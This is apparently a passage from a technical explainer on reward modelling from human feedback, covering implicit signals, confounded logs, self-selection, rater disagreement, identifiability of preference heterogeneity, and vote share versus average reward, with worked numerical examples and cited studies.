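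Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies a response when they are satisfied with it and inclined to act. One network uses the text to estimate the chance that the user is satisfied, and another estimates the chance that the user is inclined to act. Together, these estimates give the probability that a user who didn't copy the response was satisfied anyway, and training uses these probabilities in place of the missing labels. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the probabilities are correct.

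Copies alone do not determine those probabilities. A copy rate of 7% could mean that 70% of users are satisfied and 10% of them copy, or that 10% are satisfied and 70% of them copy. In the first case, 68% of the users who don't copy are satisfied, and in the second, only 3% are. Without outside information, how the two networks divide the observed rate between them depends on their design and training.

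In tests on three preference data sets, ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a model that counted silence as dislike. However, the researchers simulated the copying and gave each response one true label, so their tests did not include users who disagreed about the same response.

### Doubly robust estimates

An analyst can also apply a doubly robust estimate, which combines weighting with prediction, to missing feedback. For each user, let R be 1 if the user responded and 0 otherwise, let Y be the opinion, p the estimated propensity, and g the predicted opinion. The estimate is the average over all users of

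g + R (Y − g) / p.

The first term predicts a value for everyone, and the second corrects those predictions using data from the people who responded. Statisticians developed this approach in the 1990s, and Lin and colleagues applied it to training language models in 2024.

Only one of the two parts has to be right, but both can be wrong at once. This happens in the example because both parts rely on the text, which doesn't show who is satisfied. A predictor trained on the people who responded gives g = 0.4375 for everyone. The corrections for the 70 approvals and the 90 complaints then cancel exactly (70 × 0.5625 = 90 × 0.4375), and the estimate is again 44%.

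Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on texts that readers received at random. They also show that adding predictions makes the estimate more precise than weighting alone when the predictor does better than a constant and the language model generates many more texts than people have rated. But random assignment determines only who receives a text. If readers then decide whether to rate it, the developer also needs the probability that they will, which random assignment doesn't provide.

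### Tuning a model on clicks and votes

Many companies have years of records of the text they published and how the public reacted. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) examines what happens when a company trains a language model on such records. In one hypothetical case, past holiday rental listings with "affordable" in the title may have attracted more bookings because the properties were cheap, and a model trained on those records might describe a luxury property as affordable.

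Loghmani demonstrated the problem on Academia Stack Exchange, a site where users vote on answers to questions. Answers posted on Mondays had higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions and page views followed the same weekly pattern, which suggests that Monday answers scored higher because the site was busier, not because they were better written. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of each Monday answer and trained a model by direct preference optimisation to prefer the higher-scoring answer to each question.

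On 3,000 new questions, a model trained only to imitate the answers wrote "Happy" in 13.7% of its replies, close to the one-in-seven share in the data. The model trained on preferences did so in 21.2%. Preference training made the model use the greeting more, even though the voters had never seen it.

Time affected clicks on news headlines as well. The publisher Upworthy had tested alternative headlines on randomly chosen visitors, and Loghmani simulated an ordinary log by randomly keeping one headline from each test. Average click rates rose and fell from month to month, and these monthly averages were 96% to 97% correlated across separate parts of the data. A model trained on raw click rates could therefore learn to favor the topics of high-click months instead of well-written headlines. Loghmani still found useful information in such logs, but models trained on them needed stronger regularization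 to prevent overfitting.

The proposed remedy, DeconfoundLM, subtracts the estimated effect of known confounders from the reward before training. In simulations, it recovered causal relationships better than methods that ignored the confounders or added them as inputs. A company needs a record of a confounder to subtract its effect, so it can correct for the weekday or the price but not for unrecorded tastes.

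### When users pick the model

Developers and researchers also use logs to compare models, and users' tastes can affect the comparison before a model writes an answer. Suppose model A writes brief answers and model B writes detailed ones. Among 1,000 users, 300 want brevity and give A an average score of 0.9, while the other 700 give it 0.5. Everyone gives B 0.7. If everyone used A, its average would be 0.62, so B is better for this population.

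If users choose their own model, and 90% of those who want brevity pick A while 10% of the others do, A has 340 users and an average recorded score of 0.82. B's recorded average is 0.70, so A appears clearly better. Recording the prompts would not correct this comparison if both groups asked the same questions.

Users also choose whether to keep using a chatbot, so measured satisfaction can rise even if the chatbot has not improved. If 70% of users are satisfied and half of the dissatisfied ones stop using it, satisfaction among those who remain is 82%.

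Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose a design that combines a large log in which users chose their own models, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and replay. In replay, the developer runs each model again on stored prompts and collects the responses.

The experiment shows how people judge answers. Let X be the prompt, M the answer and Y the score. The average score for answer m to prompt x is

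r*(x, m) = E[Y | X = x, M = m, experiment].

In the example, random assignment gives brief answers to the whole population in its true proportions, so they average 0.62. Replay shows which answers each model writes. The value of model a on prompt x is then the average of r* over its replayed answers:

q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], with M drawn by running model a on x.

Averaging q over prompts gives the model's overall value. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay together identify both values, no matter how confounded the log is. Their proof does not use the log, though the log can reduce estimation error afterwards.

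With unlimited data, random assignment alone would identify these values for models in the experiment, since one could average the scores of each model's answers. Replay matters because experiments are small. With 200 scores and 20 models, each model has only about ten scores of its own. A scoring rule fitted to all 200 scores can be applied to every model's replayed answers, so the score for one model's brief answer also informs the estimate for another model that writes similarly.

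### What the theorem assumes

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- **Randomisation.** Within the experiment, the choice of model is unrelated to anything about the user.
- **Valid replay.** Running a model on a stored prompt gives the same distribution of answers as live use, and the experiment could have produced those answers too.
- **Stable judgements.** The same kind of user would judge the same answer in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
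- **No hidden influence on the answer.** Once the prompt and model are fixed, the user's unrecorded traits do not affect what the model writes.
- **Matching prompts.** The experiment's prompts come from the same population as those over which the developer wants to average.

The model must also affect the score only through its answer. This assumption would fail if users could see the model's name and trusted one company more than another, or if one model took much longer to reply.

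The fourth assumption is reasonable for a single question, because the stored prompt can include everything the model received. In a longer conversation, the second answer also depends on what the user wrote after the first. An expert who spots an error may point it out and get a better answer, while a beginner may thank the model and stop. Expertise then affects what the model writes, even when the opening prompt and the model are the same. Replay cannot supply the follow-up, because no user has replied to the replayed answer.

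Storing the whole conversation and replaying only the next answer solves part of the problem. It shows how model B would continue a conversation the user had with model A, but not the conversation the user would have had with B from the start. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore limit their result to single exchanges.

The experiment also needs a score from every user in it, or from a random sample of them. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 users to each of two models and collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from those who choose to respond. The first model satisfies 70% of its users, who respond as in the earlier example, so its recorded approval is 44%. The second satisfies only 60%, but its satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, so its recorded approval is 60%, higher than the better model's despite the random assignment.

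### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods for estimating the scoring rule. In the main test, 20 systems summarised 48 difficult news articles, and a language model scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. The researchers built artificial logs and experiments by sampling from these scores, with four types of user who weighted the criteria differently. Each method then recommended a system for each unseen article. A method's regret is how far its recommended system scored below the best one available.

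The table gives each method's average rank across 48 settings and how much higher its regret was than the best method's in each setting.

| Method | Use of the log and experiment | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Fits both together, with a weight chosen by testing on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Fits the log alone | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Fits the experiment alone | 2.90 | 8.8% |
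| Grounded | Fits the log, then subtracts an error estimated from the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits the log, then fits the remaining error to both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of answers from the log, then fits scores to the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The log alone came second, which suggests that confounding in this test seldom changed which system looked best for an article. We can't assume the same is true of real users, because the users in this test were artificial. For methods that relied on the experiment, the size of the experiment mattered more than the size of the log. With a log of 2,000 records and the simpler of two scoring formulas, raising the number of randomised scores from 20 to 200 cut EXP-Only's regret from 0.0170 to 0.0121, while CVCI's stayed at 0.0128.

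A second test used software patches, and its results depended on what counted as a good patch. Representation-EXP had 0.0039 less regret than the better of OBS-Only and CVCI when the score ignored whether a patch fixed the fault and rewarded only features such as its size and focus, but 0.0415 more when fixing the fault had full weight. Its compact description came from records of the patches' appearance, which contained little information about whether they worked, so its scoring rule could not represent that feature and the experiment could not correct the rule for it.

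Doubly robust correction also had mixed results. In the summary test, it reduced the average error in OBS-Only's estimates of the systems' overall values from 0.048 to 0.039, but raised EXP-Only's from 0.084 to 0.161. The correction removes bias by adding an average of observed errors, and in a small experiment that average is very noisy. EXP-Only had no bias from self-selection to remove, so the correction mostly added noise.

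The answers in both tests were real, but no actual users chose between the models. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

### Selection by the people who collect the data

Even when every rater answers every question, the estimate depends on how the raters were chosen. Lin and colleagues define the value of a language model as the average response in the population from which the raters come, so the estimate excludes any part of the public outside that population. Suppose the pool of raters resembles 70% of a chatbot's users, and 60% of the pool prefer a response. Without assumptions about the other users, the overall rate could be anything from 42% to 72%. Weighting by age or country narrows this range only if people who join an annotation firm have the same preferences as people of the same age and country who don't.

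Developers also decide which judgements to keep. Nvidia, for example, dropped samples on which even the most similar judgements differed widely. The effect of such filtering is easiest to calculate for a stricter rule, under which three raters judge each pair independently and the developer keeps only unanimous results.

If 90% of people prefer one response in a pair, three raters all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). If 60% prefer it, all three agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). If a collection starts with equal numbers of both kinds of pair and only the pairs with full agreement are kept, 72% of the remaining pairs are ones with a 90% preference.

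Requiring three raters to agree also exaggerates the apparent preference within the contested pairs that remain. The majority's choice wins in 0.6³ / 0.28 = 77% of them instead of 60%. The gap in Bradley–Terry scores rises from 0.41 to 1.22, exactly three times its true size. The gap triples for every pair because the rule cubes the odds, which triples their logarithm. With the drift penalty set at β = 1, a trained model would multiply the odds of the majority's choice by 3.4 instead of 1.5.

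An analyst who knows the rule can undo this distortion by dividing the gaps by three. The analyst has no such formula if staff remove pairs that seem "too subjective", or if the release doesn't say how many judgements each pair had. If staff remove a contested topic entirely, the reward model will still score answers on it, based on what it learned from other topics.

Some training methods reduce the influence of contested judgements without deleting them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers a single true label and prioritises labels with high consensus. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* relaxes the requirement that a reward model fit every label, so that training can ignore outliers. Both aim to remove errors, as do firms that dismiss inconsistent raters. But if 30% of raters reliably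 prefer a shorter answer, a method that assumes one true label will treat their choices as mistakes, and they will appear less reliable the more consistently they disagree with the majority.

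## Reading disagreement as noise, differing values or no preference

Whether a minority's choices are mistakes depends on why raters disagree, which may not be clear from the choices alone. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge the same two responses once, and half choose response A. Three different populations could produce that split. The raters may form two firm camps of equal size. They may have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. Or they may all waver, so that the same person would choose A on one occasion and B on another.

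A developer would want to treat these populations differently. If people waver, more labels will average out the noise. If there are two camps, no single answer can please both, and the developer might offer each camp its own. If nobody has a preference, the labels should probably not influence training.

### What a single forced choice identifies

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* works out how much of this a data set can reveal. It supposes that a rater looking at a pair prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference. The last state covers ties, refusals and responses that the rater cannot compare. Each rater has a stable probability of being in each state. Let a be a rater's probability of having no preference, and let m be the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. Three quantities then describe the population:

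- Aggregate preference, μ, is the average of m across raters. It runs from −1, when everyone always prefers B, to 1, when everyone always prefers A.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across raters. It is zero if all raters have the same probabilities, however often their choices differ.
- Non-binary mass, α, is the average of a, or how often raters have no strict preference.

The table gives these quantities for the three populations, along with what a researcher would observe.

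| | Everyone wavers | Two firm camps | Nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate preference μ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent disagreement τ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-binary mass α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forced choices that favour A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two different raters disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A rater contradicts an earlier choice | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Raters abstain if they can | 0% | 0% | 100% |

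The first rows of observations are identical, and the reason is simple. A rater prefers A with probability (1 − a + m) / 2. If raters without a preference flip a fair coin, a further a / 2 is added, and the rater chooses A with probability (1 + m) / 2. Averaging over raters gives

P(A chosen) = (1 + μ) / 2.

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so single, anonymous forced choices identify μ and nothing else. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

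α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both limits follow from |m| ≤ 1 − a, which holds because the three probabilities add up to 1. Averaging this inequality over raters gives the first limit. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most |m|, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from that average gives the variance τ, so τ is at most 1 − α − μ², which is the second limit.

Every point within the limits is also possible. If all raters are alike, with a = α and m = μ, then τ is zero. If a share α of raters never has a preference and everyone else always prefers the same response, τ reaches its upper limit. Mixing these two populations in different proportions produces every value in between without changing the choice rate.

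Suppose 70% of raters choose A, so that μ = 0.4. Everyone may choose A 70% of the time, which makes τ and α both zero. Alternatively, 70% of raters may always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, which makes τ = 0.84. A third possibility is that 40% always prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and split evenly, which makes α = 0.6 and τ = 0.24. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations. For any two of them, the error rates of a test based only on such labels add up to at least 100%, so the test is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

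The fair-coin assumption may be too generous, because raters without a preference may instead pick the longer response or the one on the left. In that case, even μ is not identified. As an extreme example, suppose 70% of raters have no preference and all pick A because it is longer, while the other 30% all prefer B. A would again receive 70% of the choices, although every rater with a preference prefers B. Randomising the layout would deal with a habit of picking the left-hand response, but not with a habit of picking the longer one.

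### Asking twice and allowing raters to abstain

Persistent disagreement can be identified if some raters judge the same pair twice. A choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and m is the expected value of a rater's choice. If a rater's two choices are independent draws from the same probabilities, the expected value of their product is m². Across raters, the average product is therefore μ² + τ, where μ is the mean of m and τ, the persistent disagreement, is its variance. Single choices identify μ, so subtracting μ² from the average product gives τ.

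The result has a simple form in terms of disagreement:

- Two different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²) / 2.
- One rater gives two different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ) / 2.

The gap between the rate at which two different raters disagree and the rate at which a rater's own two answers differ is τ / 2. In the 70% example, two different raters disagree 42% of the time under all three explanations. A rater's own two answers differ 42% of the time if everyone wavers, 0% of the time if raters form two camps with fixed preferences, and 30% of the time if 60% of raters have no preference. In the last case τ is 0.24, so the gap is 12 percentage points.

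The calculation fails if raters remember their first answer. Suppose everyone wavers between A and B, but 40% of raters remember what they chose and repeat it to be consistent. Their two answers never differ, so within-rater disagreement falls from 50% to 30%, and the estimate of τ rises from 0 to 0.4. The researcher would wrongly conclude that some raters have stable, opposing preferences. A longer wait between the two judgements makes remembering less likely, but it also gives people time to change their minds, which lowers the estimate.

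Wavering and having no preference both produce inconsistent answers, so repeated judgements cannot distinguish them, but an abstain button can. If raters abstain whenever they have no strict preference, the abstention rate is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is μ. One round of judgements with an abstain button still leaves τ unidentified, so identifying all three quantities requires both repeats and abstentions. A later section covers the evidence on how often raters have no opinion.

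A single "abstain" button also combines different reasons for abstaining. A rater may find two answers equally good, or may be unable to weigh a kind answer against a frank one. With separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare", the researcher could identify how common each reason is. If raters who are allowed to abstain also judge the same pair twice, the researcher can learn whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether people who often abstain lean towards A or B when they do choose.

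High persistent disagreement does not prove that people have different values, because raters who consistently read the instructions differently would also produce it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* makes this point about its own measure, which detects any stable difference between people, whatever its source.

### How many judgements this takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether τ and α lie above or below chosen thresholds, and each is at least Γ away from its threshold. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* gives sample sizes that guarantee the right answer with probability 1 − δ. For one pair of responses, with Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they are:

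- repeat pairs: (32 / Γ²) ln(6 / δ) ≈ 15,300
- single labels: (128 / Γ²) ln(6 / δ) ≈ 61,300
- labels with an abstain option: (2 / Γ²) ln(6 / δ) ≈ 960

These numbers are sufficient, but far larger than necessary. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers the worst possible distribution of answers. The proof also adds up the chances of error as if they never overlapped, and it requires each estimate to be within half the margin of the truth. The largest number, for single labels, comes from assuming that an error in μ could produce twice as large an error in μ². That is nearly true when almost everyone agrees, but when choices are evenly split, an error of 0.05 in μ changes μ² by only 0.0025, while the proof allows for 0.1.

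A normal approximation gives a more realistic estimate of how much data is needed. For an evenly split pair, about 400 repeat pairs would put the estimate of τ within 0.1 of the true value 95% of the time, and about 100 labels with an abstain option would do the same for α. But most pairs in existing data sets have only a handful of judgements. Developers could collect repeats and abstentions for a small calibration subset, as the study proposes, but would then have to assume that other pairs resemble those in the subset.

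The study's own tests used simulated answers to 360 pairs. Each pair had 512 single labels, and at most 64 repeat pairs and 64 labels with an abstain option. The task was to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise or ask for more information. Single labels alone did no better than chance. Adding repeats made it possible to recognise pairs that called for personalisation, and adding abstentions did the same for pairs where many raters had no preference. Only adding both reliably separated all three cases.

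### Why more pairs do not solve the problem

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that if each rater makes only one choice between two responses, a reward model's training data can't reveal how tastes vary, even when choices are compared across many different pairs. They assume that a rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights β that differ between raters, and they aim to learn the distribution of β in the population.

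Suppose half the raters have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. If d is the difference in features between two responses, the share of raters who choose the first is

½ σ(β · d) + ½ σ(−β · d) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every pair splits evenly, whatever its features and whatever β is. The records would be the same if the two camps detested each other's favourites or if nobody cared about any feature at all.

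The problem also arises in populations that are not evenly divided. Suppose 60% of raters give detail a weight of 1, and the rest divide equally between weights of k and −k. This second group splits evenly on every pair whatever the value of k, so the data contain no information about how strongly its members like or dislike detail.

### Choosing among three responses

Asking raters to choose among three responses instead of two can help distinguish opposing preferences from indifference. Suppose they choose among a brief, a medium and a detailed answer, with −1, 0 and 1 units of detail. If nobody cares about detail, each answer gets a third of the choices. If half the raters give detail a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2, the brief and detailed answers get 44% each and the medium one gets 12%. In both cases, every two-way comparison would be even. The medium answer does badly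 in the second case because each group prefers one of the other two, and this shows up only when raters can choose among all three.

Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three or more responses per rater can identify the whole distribution of tastes, given infinitely many raters. Besides the weighted-sum scores and logistic-type noise, the theorem has these conditions:

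- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of the powers of β to determine its distribution, as they do for a normal distribution.
- The features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero.
- A rater's weights are independent of the features of the prompts and responses shown.

The second condition rules out features that always vary together, such as accuracy and length in an earlier example. The third fails when raters write their own prompts, as they did for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Chidambaram and colleagues justify this condition by saying that annotators receive prompts at random.

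Many two-way choices from the same rater would also work if the comparisons differ in enough ways, because the rater's choice rates then give equations with only one solution for β. But the number of varied comparisons each rater must judge grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has thousands.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar result without describing responses by their features. They give each response a score that is normally distributed across people, and allow the scores of different responses to be correlated. If two responses have positively correlated scores, people who like one tend to like the other. A developer can use these correlations for personalisation, by predicting what someone will want next from what they chose before.

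Two-way choices cannot identify these correlations when there are three or more responses. In the simplest case, every response has the same average score, and each pair splits evenly whatever the correlations. But suppose that two of three responses are nearly identical detailed answers and the third is brief. In a three-way choice, the brief answer would get about half the votes, and the detailed answers would share the rest. If the three scores were unrelated and equally variable, each would get a third.

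The proof uses the fact that only differences between scores affect choices. With three responses, these differences form a normal distribution on a plane, and the six possible rankings divide the plane into six slices. Two-way and three-way choice rates together give the probability of each slice, since

P(i over j over k) = P(j over k) − P(j is the best of the three).

These six probabilities determine the average scores and the correlations, apart from the overall level and scale. Combining the results for different groups of three extends this to any number of responses.

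Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also show that the number of judgements needed grows with the square of the number of responses, and that no method could do much better. Halving the probability of the rarest ranking multiplies the sample size sufficient for their guarantee by about 17 million, but that sample size is an upper bound, and much smaller samples may be enough in practice.

### How much three-way choices help in practice

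In simulations by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, models received a person's ranking of four options and predicted which of two others the person would prefer. When all options had equal average scores and random correlations, a model trained on two-way choices was right 51% of the time, and one trained on three-way choices was right 67% of the time.

The gains were smaller for real tastes in sushi, jokes and films. Training the correlated model on three-way rather than two-way data improved its accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, but even then it never beat a standard model without correlations by more than about 2 points. Some options were simply more popular than others, so average scores already predicted most of the predictable choices.

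Correlations were more useful for choosing a set of options. For the best menu of two kinds of sushi, the standard model picked fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The correlated model paired tuna with sea urchin, a divisive option whose fans tend to like tuna less, so more people found their favourite on the menu. A similar choice arises when a chatbot shows users two alternative answers.

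Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on language models, using simulated people with three personalities. Two of the personalities had exactly opposite tastes, and each person made one choice. The researchers trained several models without personality labels, then matched each personality with the model that suited it best. With two-way choices, these models ordered test pairs correctly 51.5% and 55.0% of the time for the opposed personalities. With three-way choices, both figures rose to 58.4%, but accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%, which suggests that the groups were still hard to find even though they were identifiable in theory.

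### What pooled choices measure

Most reward models give each response one score for everybody. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's inputs. Examples include the rater's identity, the objective the rater was following, the day of the week and momentary errors of judgement. Fitting one score per response to such data ranks responses by Borda count, the average-win-rate rule introduced earlier, whether or not the developer would have chosen that rule.

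The reason is that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry scores s satisfy, for each response i,

Σ σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ P(i chosen over j),

where both sums run over the other responses j. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so the response with the higher score must also have the higher average win rate.

A win rate mostly measures how many people prefer something, not how strongly they prefer it. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

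Pooling also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater whose favourite answer has one close rival can help the favourite by voting against the rival in every comparison, even when they think the other answer is worse.

### Vote share and average reward

The difference between counting votes and averaging rewards can change which response wins. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 4 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time. Response A therefore wins

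0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 51.7%

of the labels. But the average reward for A minus the average reward for B is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5,

so B is better on average. A pooled reward model would put A ahead by 0.07. It would do exactly the same if every rater preferred A by 0.07, in which case A really would have the higher average reward. Since both populations produce the same labels, anonymous choices between two responses cannot determine which one has the higher average.

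*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this for any smooth relation between rewards and choice probabilities. It also shows that pooling can favour an answer that few people like much. In one example, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each alternative, although its average reward is 1, compared with 1.33 for the long and short summaries.

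Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned neither way. The third answer ranked first by Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Across 1,519 survey questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases and the winner in 136, but it does not affect average reward.

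Shirali and colleagues argue that average reward is the natural target for a single model that has to serve everyone. Choices don't determine the level of each group's reward scores, so a rule for combining the scores should rank responses the same way after 100 is added to all of one group's scores. Averaging meets this requirement, but choosing the response with the best score for the worst-off group does not, because adding 100 can change which group is worst off. Their proof covers rules that judge each response using only the groups' scores for that response. Chidambaram and colleagues use a rule outside that class. It minimises the largest loss any group suffers compared with the model that would suit that group best.

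Averaging still requires comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences, and a large score gap may come from careful judging instead of strong feeling. For example, someone can consistently prefer one font to another without caring much about fonts. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social and political question, and they warn against treating a model trained this way as a representation of what people collectively value.

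### Remedies that do not need rater identities

Anonymous raters can provide abstentions, three-way choices and numerical ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* shows that fitting ratings by least squares recovers the average utility even when the raters' identities are hidden. In the 70–30 example, ratings would put B ahead by 0.5 if everyone used the rating scale the same way.

*Distributional Preference Learning* still learns from choices between two responses, but it estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context may matter. When trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data from HH-RLHF, the method detected the conflict between the two objectives. Penalising wide score ranges then made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that complied with jailbreaks, prompts designed to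 get around a model's safety training.

These ranges are useful as warnings but hard to interpret as measurements. If scores are normally distributed, a mean difference of 1 between two responses, with a standard deviation of 1, predicts the same choice rate as a mean difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this ambiguity by adding two coarse quality labels as fixed points, and reports clear improvements over other methods.

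Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward functions to match how raters split between two options. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, then 70% of the reward functions should score A higher. The method needs no rater identities or predefined groups, and a small set of functions can match these proportions accurately even for a diverse population.

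However, matching vote shares does not reveal who holds which preferences. Suppose raters split evenly between a formal and a casual answer to one prompt, and between a long and a short answer to another. One set of reward functions could represent the raters who prefer formal answers as also preferring long ones, and another could represent them as preferring short ones. Both sets would match the votes. The approach also represents raters who waver between two responses as two groups with opposing preferences, since a 50–50 split requires half of the reward functions to favour each response.

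### Remedies that link choices to raters

Other remedies require a record of which choices came from the same person, though a random identification number is enough. These include repeat judgements and mixture methods that use several choices per rater to sort raters into types.

The method of Chidambaram and colleagues alternates between two steps. It first estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, based on how well that type's model predicts the rater's choices. It then retrains each type's model, giving more weight to raters who probably belong to that type. Suppose two types are the same size, and one type's model gives each of a rater's choices a probability of 80% while the other gives it 40%. After one choice, the rater has a 67% chance of belonging to the first type. This rises to 89% after three choices and 99.9% after ten.

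Chidambaram and colleagues tested a mixture of preference types on simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using national opinion polls and 32 questions per person. The mixture was more accurate than a single model for everyone in Britain and Pakistan but less accurate in Indonesia and Mexico, with differences of 0.7 to 2.9 points. The analyst also has to choose the number of types, and real tastes probably vary by degrees. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure can reach different answers from different starting points.

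Shirali and colleagues need only two choices from each rater to estimate how much preferences vary. They use this estimate to correct direct preference optimisation for the difference between vote share and average reward. In a small simulation, the correction brought trained models closer to the best average reward. It is an approximation that works best when people differ moderately. In the 70–30 example, tastes differ too widely, and the corrected score closest to the ordinary fit still puts A ahead, by 0.12.

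The average score gap can be recovered exactly if a representative of every type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all the representatives agree. The odds of unanimous agreement on A rather than B are the product of the odds for each type, so their logarithm is the sum of the types' score gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. If ten raters represent the population in the 70–30 example, the logarithm is 7 × 1 − 3 × 4 = −5, and dividing by ten gives the correct gap of −0.5. Keeping unanimous judgements by raters drawn at random would instead give the pooled gap of 0.07 after the same division.

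The method discards a great deal of data, because all ten raters would agree in only about one comparison in 10,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, no training objective of this direct kind can use the comparisons on which raters disagree and still be guaranteed to reach the right answer. They tested the method on HH-RLHF responses with artificial labels from three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct preference optimisation.

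A developer can avoid the waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, because disagreements between types count as ordinary data about each type. The developer can then relabel the original pairs with the averaged scores and train a single language model on the result. This method requires enough judgements from every type and a way to tell which type each rater belongs to.

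## Testing whether a label records a preference

Sorting raters into types or averaging their scores assumes that each recorded choice expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should test this assumption before deciding how to combine the choices. They distinguish four things that a label may be:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion and responds only because the task requires it.
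- A constructed preference is a judgement that the rater forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Other considerations might lead to a different answer the next day.
- A measurement artefact comes from the form or the procedure, for example when a rater misreads the instructions.
- A settled preference exists before the question, and the rater would express it again on another day or in response to another wording.

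Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably record stable preferences. They are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where many raters may never have considered the question before.

### Unstable answers in surveys

Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) reports that when interviewers ask people the same political question a few months apart, typically only about half give the same answer both times. That figure is for questions with two positions, a middle option and a "don't know". In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse suggested that many people have no meaningful opinion on such issues and pick an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Christopher Achen replied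 in 1975 that people's opinions are mostly stable and their answers vary because the questions are vague.

The rate at which people repeat their answers cannot show whether some people are guessing or everyone has a mild leaning. Suppose 68% of people answer a two-option question the same way twice. This could mean that 36% have firm opinions and 64% guess, since half of the guessers would repeat their answer by chance. It could also mean that everyone has a mild leaning and follows it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Asking a third time may not help, because in either case 52% would give the same answer all three times.

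*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same repeat rate, 68%, for chatbot answers. After three days, ten people looked again at 75 pairs of answers to their own questions. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better", though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

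Zaller and Feldman studied why people's survey answers change by asking people in a national telephone survey what came to mind as they considered three policy questions. They repeated the interview about a month later. Nearly everyone, including the least informed, had something relevant to say, which is evidence against pure guessing. But on a typical issue, about two-thirds of people mentioned considerations on both sides over the two interviews. Zaller and Feldman argue that people have partly conflicting ideas, and that their answers depend on how they understand the question at the time.

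### Answers that depend on the question

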